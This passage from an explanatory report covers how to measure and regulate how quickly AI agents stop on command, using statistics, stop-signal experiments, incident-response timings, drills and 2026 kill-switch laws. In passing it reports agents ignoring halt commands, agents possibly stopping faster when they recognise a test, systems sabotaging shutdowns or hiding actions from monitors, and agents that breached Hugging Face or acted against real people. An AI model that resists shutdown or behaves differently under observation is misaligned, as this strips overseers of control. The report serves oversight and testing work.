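Some runs end because the agent has finished its job, as happened when Munirathinam's agents ignored their halts. The simplest remedy is to give the agent more work than it could finish while the recorder is watching. Where this isn't possible, testers can use the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, which counts each trial only for as long as it lasted. Suppose that in five trials the agent stops after 2, 4 and 9 seconds, finishes its job after 5 seconds without having stopped, and is still working after 60 seconds. The estimate multiplies the shares that continued at each stop:

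- at 2 seconds, 4 of 5 trials continued: 80 percent
- at 4 seconds, 3 of the remaining 4 continued: 80 × 3/4 = 60 percent
- at 9 seconds, 1 of the remaining 2 continued: 60 × 1/2 = 30 percent

About 30 percent of stops therefore take longer than 9 seconds. Counting the finished job as a successful stop would have given 20 percent. The method assumes that finishing the job is unrelated to ignoring the command, which is doubtful for an agent that ignores the command because it has nearly finished.

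### A faster median and a worse tail

Suppose the company is choosing between two harness designs and runs ten random trials of each. The table lists the cessation latencies in seconds, in order of size.

| Design | Latencies | Median | Mean of the trials that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 9, over 120 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| B | 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

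Design A has the better median, and also the better mean if the tester leaves out the trial that never stopped. But if the company can allow 5 seconds for the stop, B stops in time in every trial and A fails twice. In the trial that never stopped, the agent would have sent about 23 more payments, worth €11,500, during the two minutes of observation. Results like A's could come from a harness that cancels model calls immediately but can't cancel one particular tool.

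Ten trials of each design are too few to settle the choice. If the designs were equally prone to slow stops, both slow results would come from A about 24 percent of the time. B's slowest stop took 2.6 seconds, but with ten trials the company can be 95 percent confident only that at least 74 percent of B's stops take no longer than that. If it then ran 299 trials of B and the slowest took 3.1 seconds, it could be fairly sure that no more than one stop in a hundred would take longer than 3.1 seconds.

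### How machine builders measure stopping

Engineers who install light curtains usually take only about ten measurements of stopping time. *Measuring devices keep equipment in a safe performance mode* (Brenner, 2018) describes the instrument they use. It triggers the stop during the dangerous part of the machine's cycle, for instance by moving a flag into the light curtain, and measures to the millisecond how long the movement takes to end.

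Brenner, whose company specialises in machine safeguarding, writes that engineers then put the mean of at least ten measurements into the distance formula. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, as reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, warns against using the mean alone because about half of all stops would take longer. It makes an exception for machines whose stopping time is monitored. The two positions may differ less than they seem to, since the American formula that Brenner gives for mechanical presses adds extra time for a brake monitor to allow for normal variation. For the 2024 edition, Pilz advises using the highest of ten measurements.

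Ten measurements can be enough for a press because it repeats the same movement with the same brake, and engineers usually know which point in the cycle gives the longest stop. The 2010 edition also allows testers to use the mean plus three standard deviations instead of the highest value, but this assumes that the results follow a bell curve, which an agent's stopping times often don't. If the tester of design A had seen only its eight fast results, this rule would have given 0.74 seconds, even though another stop took 9 seconds.

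The 2010 edition also advises against removing outliers unless the engineer can safely assume a measurement error. This matters even more for agents, because the test is meant to find their rare slow stops. The standard's list of what to record includes the measuring equipment and its calibration, the date, the method, and the assumptions behind the worst case and the safe condition. For an agent, the list should also include the versions of the model and harness, the tools the agent could use, and the load on the server.

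### Timing a stop that leaves no trace

Psychologists who study how quickly people can stop an action have a harder problem, because when someone stops successfully, there is no event to time.

In the *stop-signal task*, a participant sees an arrow on a screen and presses the left or right key to match it. In some trials, a stop signal such as a cross replaces the arrow after a short delay, and the participant should not press anything. Stopping is harder when the delay is longer.

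In 1984, Logan and Cowan described this as a race between two independent processes. The arrow starts a "go" process and the signal starts a "stop" process. The person avoids pressing the key only if the stop process finishes first.

The share of failed stops shows when the stop process finishes. Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, give the example of a participant who completes 200 ordinary trials and fails to stop in 45 percent of the trials with a signal. The stop process must finish, on average, at the point by which 45 percent of ordinary key presses have already happened. That is the time of the 90th-fastest press, because 45 percent of 200 is 90. The stopping time is then

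stopping time = time of the 90th-fastest press − average delay of the stop signal

If the 90th-fastest press came 450 milliseconds after the arrow, and the stop signal came an average of 230 milliseconds after it, the person needed 220 milliseconds to stop.

Forty-five researchers, including Logan, agreed on the guide's 12 recommendations. One is to lengthen the delay before the signal each time the person stops and shorten it each time the person fails to stop, so that about half the stops fail. Researchers should not estimate a stopping time for a participant who fails on less than 25 percent or more than 75 percent of signals. For comparisons between groups, each participant needs at least 50 trials with a signal, and simulations with 25 rarely gave reliable estimates.

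The guide also recommends comparing failed stops with ordinary key presses. Failed stops should be faster, because only fast key presses finish before the stop process does. If they are slower, the key-press and stop processes are probably not independent, which makes the estimate unreliable. People also learn to wait for the signal if it comes often, so the guide recommends using it in only a quarter of trials. Sometimes the stop process never starts, which is called a *trigger failure*, and the simpler methods then overestimate the stopping time. Experimenters can detect these failures by including trials in which the signal appears together with the arrow.

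A similar method could time a commercial agent whose inner workings the tester can't see. Suppose the agent sends a payment at a predictable time, and the tester issues stop commands at different times before it:

| Command comes before the payment by | Payments that still go out |
|---|---|
| 2 s | 80% |
| 4 s | 50% |
| 6 s | 10% |
| 20 s | 10% |

A payment goes out only if the stop takes longer than the time available. Half the payments go out when the stop command comes 4 seconds ahead, so half the stops take longer than 4 seconds. The share of payments that go out stays at 10 percent even with 20 seconds' warning, so the agent probably ignores about one command in ten, the equivalent of a trigger failure. If the payment time varied, the tester would need the race model to separate fast payments from slow stops.

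### Measured times for incident response

Tests of language-model agents seldom time the whole sequence from detection to repair. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) times this sequence for a system that lets an agent respond to its own incidents. A developer writes rules in ordinary language, each specifying the tool that triggers a check, the condition to check for and the repair. For example, after running Python code, the agent might check whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder and, if so, delete the copy. The agent then ends its task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

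Xiao and colleagues tested three types of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one did chores in a simulated home, and one used a web browser. The table gives their times in seconds.

| Agent | Running the task | Detecting the incident | Containing and repairing it | Writing the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10.2 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 49.3 |
| Household | 20.8 | 8.6 | 22.2 | 94.0 |
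| Browser | 74.3 | 11.7 | 25.9 | 36.3 |

Detection and repair together took 17 to 38 seconds. That range leaves out part of the detection delay, because the check begins only after the agent finishes the harmful step. Writing the new rule took the longest. Until the rule is written, another copy of the agent could cause the same incident.

Xiao and colleagues give one figure for each stage and no measure of variation, so the table doesn't show how long the slowest responses took. In the simulated home, the system detected all 143 incidents but repaired only 134. The browser agent missed 3 of its 47 incidents. For the code agent, 18 of the 25 kinds of incident were irreversible, such as posting a sensitive file online, so a faster repair would not have helped.

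The checks also add time on safe tasks, where they raised the household agent's running time from 27 to 40 seconds and the browser agent's from 65 to 91. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a smaller, faster model could check each step while the agent waits briefly before the next one.

The 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks caused no false alarms, but with only 85 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 3.5 percent. The browser agent also completed only 8 of its 35 tasks, so the test provides less evidence about false alarms during successful work.

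### Stand-down drills

A company that buys an agent can test the stop in its own systems before relying on it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a *stand-down drill*, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to its systems and stopped all activity. Agents that will work as a team must also go through the drill together, and the article cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason.

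In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a similar drill for internet providers. An employee asks an agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a queued message to a supplier and a pending update to a customer's account. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks independently whether the pending actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks have ended and the logs show what happened. Tsipursky would not accept a green light on a dashboard as proof.

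Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes another test, for military systems. The stop would have to happen within the time the mission allows, and operators would have to show that they can continue essential work without the AI. The second requirement could shorten the decision delay, because people are more willing to press Stop if they know how they will manage afterwards.

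None of these articles reports the results of a drill. Real incidents provide some evidence, but rarely a precise stopping time. Eurasia Review recounts that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers during an evaluation in July 2026. The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but that hour includes the time people took to decide.

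A company can run a drill in an afternoon, and it can reveal a forgotten queue or a credential that still works. But a single success is weak evidence of reliability, since it rules out only failure rates above 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ten successes in a row rule out rates above 26 percent. The company should time the drill, count it among the trials aimed at the worst moments, and use the random trials to estimate percentiles.

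### What can invalidate a test

The invoice agent's window showed "Stopping" long before the payments ended. A tester, like the agent's designer, can mistake the displayed status for the actual stop. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical logistics system whose main screen confirms that an operator has suspended its authority while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments. The tester should record both the confirmation and the actual stop, because an operator who sees "Stopped" may look away while payments are still going out.

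An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. A language model that reads invoices from "Test Supplier Ltd" for exactly €500 each might infer that it is being tested and stop sooner than it would in real use. Realistic invoices help, and so does starting each trial in a new session, because a model that can see three earlier interrupts in its conversation may expect a fourth, much as people in the stop-signal task learn to wait for the signal.

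The best check is to compare the test with real stops. Suppose the test found that at most 1 percent of stops should take longer than 3.1 seconds, but 9 of the next 200 real stops take longer. If the true rate were 1 percent, 9 or more slow stops would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such samples, so the agent or its working conditions probably differ from those in the test.

Systems also change after testing. The sensor maker SICK measures machines' stopping times, and the Dutch trade association FHI says owners need a measurement before a machine's first use, after major changes and when they expect wear in parts such as brakes. Software doesn't wear out, but a new model, a new tool or a longer time limit can lengthen a stop. A seemingly unrelated change to the harness can too, as Knight Capital found after it moved Power Peg's counter without retesting the function. A company that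 can't run 299 trials after every update could run 59 random ones, which put an upper limit on the 95th percentile, and repeat the trials aimed at the worst moments. It should also ask the model's provider to announce changes, since the provider can replace the model without the customer doing anything. Observer suggests that large buyers make independent test results a condition of purchase and keep the right to suspend the system, but buyers still have to check the permissions and connections they set up.

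Finally, a system can achieve a short stopping time by stopping too readily, so the test needs decoys, such as an invoice that contains the words "stop all payments", a message meant for another agent, or a forged command without a valid signature. The agent should keep working when it receives any of these. Suppose a third harness design stops within half a second but also halts at 4 percent of decoys. If the company's agent meets 50 such messages a day, that design would halt it needlessly about twice a day, and staff might begin restarting it without checking why it stopped.

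## What laws and official guidance require

The AI laws, bills and official guidelines of 2026 call for the ability to stop a system, and some call for stopping it "immediately", but they don't give companies that run AI agents a limit in seconds. By contrast, an engineer who installs a light curtain can look up how fast the machine must stop, and UN Regulation No. 157 specifies when a car must begin its stop. The EU's older rules for algorithmic trading come closer than the AI rules, with a five-second limit for raising an alarm.

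### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Under paragraph 4(e), the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

The words "safe state" rule out some fast stops, such as cutting the power to a robot arm that is holding a heavy part. But the Act does not define a safe state or set a time for reaching one, so a system that took an hour to stop could comply. The duty also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so what it requires of any particular design is open to argument. The technical standards that European standards bodies write to support the Act could still set a time limit.

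The duty does not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Article 14 would probably never apply to the invoice agent, because paying a company's own bills is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

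### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is a bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would direct the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to make certain companies keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop *inference*, the process by which a trained model produces output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
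- shut the system down

The bill applies only to companies that offer others a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year.

DHS would also have to consider, though not necessarily adopt, graduated measures for when there is a credible risk of an incident. A company might throttle the system, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it or shut it down. It might also move services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version, which resembles the controlled stop of a machine.

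Once DHS determines that an incident has occurred, it could order the company to act. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users, and confirm that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable." This deadline covers the stop only indirectly, since a company can't confirm a stop that it hasn't made. The deadline also depends on how the company designed its system. If one company's shutdown takes a minute and another's takes six hours, each can argue that it acted as soon as was practicable.

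The bill does set deadlines for incident reports and appeals. A company has 15 days to report an incident, 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order and 60 days to go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. But a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A shutdown that took six hours because of a faulty script might therefore cost the company nothing if it fixed the script within that time.

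DHS would have to verify, through audits, system data or inspections, that the company had obeyed an order. The bill does not itself require a trial beforehand, so a company might not fully test a shutdown until an emergency.

The definition of an incident in Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill excludes anything that happens within structured testing, so the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

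Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended on 3 January. Otherwise its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Other American proposals

On 18 November 2026 California's government published recommendations for mandatory AI safety standards. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that they include authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, along with independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and use. The state also recently enacted two laws, one to create independent verification organisations and one to set up a register of AI auditors. The shutdown power is not law, but the incoming governor has said he will work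 on the recommendations with the legislature from January.

The day after California's announcement, three members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would let the federal government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI objects that neither proposal specifies what evidence would show such a danger or an emergency, so officials would have to decide under pressure. This leaves the decision delay without a limit. Bureau of AI advises companies to write down in advance which events call for a shutdown, who decides, how long the shutdown takes and what else stops working, and then to run a live drill where they can. A company that followed this advice would know its stopping time, but none of the proposals requires companies to know it.

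### What the official guidance adds

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends that people be able to monitor agents live and interrupt them during a task, and that organisations be able to restore a version of the agent known to behave well. It doesn't specify how quickly an agent must stop, but several of its recommendations would limit the delay. Credentials that expire when the job ends limit how long a forgotten sub-agent can act, and a component that cuts off long-running tasks limits the wait for the next check for an interrupt.

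The guidance also calls for agents that stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and for systems that keep partly working when something fails. These two aims can conflict. If a hospital's scheduling agent becomes unsure about one appointment, it could stop altogether or continue with the others, and the hospital must choose one before it can define a safe state.

The agencies admit that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. One of their remedies is a rule that automatically restricts an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, which removes the delay of waiting for a person to decide.

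The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the agencies behind the joint guidance, published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC says organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by cutting an agent's network access and its link to the model. If only the link to the model is cut, the invoice agent can't choose another payment, but a script it has already started can keep sending them. Cutting network access as well stops the script from reaching the bank, though any payment the bank has already queued will still clear. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace this advice.

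The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Principle 8 of its companion report on agents defines interruptibility as people's ability, at any point, to "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" what an agent does, using a mechanism the agent can't tamper with. Developers should put that mechanism outside the agent's reasoning, and whoever controls the agent's environment is responsible for both halting the agent and undoing its effects. Reversal matters for the invoice agent because its last payment was still waiting at the bank after the agent had stopped.

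Bengio and colleagues also describe Chinese guidance that calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems, and a Singaporean case study that puts the kill switch on a separate system from the agent. "At any point" and "one-click" describe when and how easily a person can give the command, but an agent could satisfy both and still take ten minutes to stop. The companion report leaves the retirement of agents to future work, including how to revoke their credentials and end their sub-agents and background tasks. In an emergency, those steps often determine when the system reaches its safe state.

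### Why trading rules contain a number

Since 2018, investment firms in the EU that trade by algorithm have had to follow a regulation called RTS 6. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it is connected to. It must also monitor its trading in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

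The five-second limit applies to detection, while cancellation must only happen "immediately". Even so, a supervisor can prove that a firm missed the five-second limit. Knight Capital accumulated billions of dollars in unwanted positions without any automatic alarm. At the average rate it built them up, five seconds would have added about $12 million.

Several features of trading made a numerical time limit possible. The event that should cause an alert, such as an order that exceeds a limit, is already recorded by computer, so nobody has to judge when it happened. EU rules have also required high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time, so clock error is negligible when measuring five seconds. A firm knows which exchanges it is connected to, and each one confirms a cancellation. RTS 6 also requires the firm to know which algorithm and which trader,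 desk or client is responsible for each order, so the firm can't lose track of an order the way it could lose track of a sub-agent.

The orders also have a simple safe state, in which none are still waiting to be executed. The firm may still hold shares it doesn't want, so cancelling the orders removes only part of the risk.

RTS 6 also requires a firm to test its systems with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months.

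An AI agent with a web browser has no fixed list of places where it can act, and people can disagree about when it began to "lose control". But many agents do narrower jobs. The invoice agent deals with one bank, which records its payments to the second, and anyone with access to the account can check whether the agent has reached its safe state. For such an agent, a numerical limit would be about as easy to write as it was for trading.

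| Rule or guidance | Ability it asks for | Time it sets | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Halt in a safe state | None | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Stop, restrict or shut down | "As soon as practicable" | Bill in committee |
| California's recommendations | Shutdown on the state's order | Immediate | Not law |
| Joint agency guidance | Interrupt during a task | None | Advice |
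| NCSC advice | Halt all autonomous activity | Immediate | Interim advice |
| Singapore Consensus, Principle 8 | Pause, redirect, stop and reverse | None | Advice |
| RTS 6 | Cancel all unexecuted orders | Immediate, with alerts in five seconds | In force since 2018 |

### The dispute over kill switches

Critics doubt that a switch could reach every copy of a model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that companies can turn off individual servers, but that the strongest systems run across many computers, and that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Anyone can download some models, and no company can switch off a copy on somebody else's machine. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models are only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones.

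The bill's design partly answers this objection. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that each company would have to be able to disable its own systems and would carry out any order itself, so there would be no single government button. That is feasible for a model that runs only on servers the company controls, although OpenAI took six days after its last staff report of a complete shutdown to find and stop a version it had missed. The objection still holds for stolen or downloaded copies, so a law could not guarantee that every copy of a model would be stopped.

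Another worry is that a shutdown would harm everyone who relies on the system. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that have built their services on a model. A mistaken order could also stay in force for days, because a company's request for reconsideration would not suspend it and DHS would have five days to answer.

Supporters can point to the bill's graduated measures and to its requirement that DHS consider the risk to critical infrastructure. If one customer's agents are causing the harm, the company can suspend only that account. Backups help only if customers can switch to them in time. If an ambulance service needs ten minutes to move its dispatchers to an older system, a shutdown that takes effect within one minute would leave it without either system for at least nine minutes. The company could cut off its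 other customers first, or the ambulance service could practise switching until it needs less time. An earlier version of the same model isn't always a safe backup, because it may share the fault that caused the shutdown.

An emergency order may also come too late. Under the bill, DHS can issue one only after determining that an incident has occurred and consulting two other parts of the government. One kind of incident requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Others, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor, can occur before anyone is harmed. But the company has 15 days to report them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had access to its systems for about two days at most.

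A company that uses the same mechanism on its own initiative can act much sooner. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so within about an hour in the July 2026 incident. AISI reports that agents had acted against real people and organisations 19 times, across 10 of 122 runs of one test. A quicker stop could have prevented only the actions that came after the discovery. The objection is therefore a strong argument against relying on government orders, but a weak one against the mechanism that the bill would require companies to build.

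The last dispute is over whether a minimum rule also becomes the maximum. This can happen by law, if a federal rule prevents states from setting stricter ones. As introduced, another bill on advanced AI, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that give people more protection, and that Lieu would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a maximum.

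If the law allowed an agent 30 seconds to stop, a company whose agent stopped in 3 could give it slower tools and still comply. A limit on overrun, meaning what the agent does after a stop command, would discourage this. Suppose the law let the invoice agent send no more than €1,000 after the command. At one payment every 5.2 seconds, an agent that stopped within 5 seconds could send at most one more payment, so each payment could be as large as €1,000. An agent that took 10 seconds could send two, so each could be no larger than €500. The company could therefore make larger payments if its agent stopped faster. ISO 13855 creates a similar incentive, because a light curtain can be placed closer to a press that stops sooner.

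### A time requirement that someone could test

"The agent must stop immediately" is not testable. The invoice agent's designer, the engineer and the treasurer measured 0.2, 8 and 90 seconds for the same stop, and any of them could have called it immediate. A requirement has to settle five things that they could otherwise dispute:

| What it must state | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent, its sub-agents, queued jobs, scheduled payments and credentials |
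| Safe state | The bank shows no pending payment and rejects a new one |
| Time and percentile | At least 99 percent of stops reach the safe state within 45 seconds of the command, with 95 percent confidence |
| Load | Twice the largest number of agents that the company ran at once in the past six months |
| Verifier | An outside tester who chooses when to interrupt and reads the bank's own records |

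The original agent would fail unless someone recalled its last payment in time. If the safe state were defined differently, for example as "the agent has sent its last request", the agent would pass even though its last payment would still go through.

A limit on the 99th percentile of stopping time does not cover the slowest 1 percent of stops, and no number of trials can show that a stop will never take longer than a given time. The requirement could instead cover these cases by specifying a safeguard in the system's design, for example that the bank refuses any payment whose permit has expired.

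Load and scope are harder to settle for a large AI service than for one company's agent. No provider will shut down a service with millions of users 299 times to estimate a percentile. It can test its servers one at a time, but each must be far more reliable than 99 percent. If a service runs on 1,000 servers and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to stop in time, at least one will fail in about 10 percent of full shutdowns. To show with 95 percent confidence that the servers' failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the provider needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 30 per server, which it could collect during routine restarts. It would still need to test a whole data centre occasionally, because a fault in the system that sends the commands could affect every server at once.

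A verifier needs enough access to find an unfavourable result. Bureau of AI argues that a reviewer who sees only what a laboratory selects is external but not independent. California's verification organisations could test stopping times independently if the state gave them a specific time to check. The federal AI Kill Switch Act would have DHS publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days of becoming law, and those standards could state a stopping time for each kind of system.
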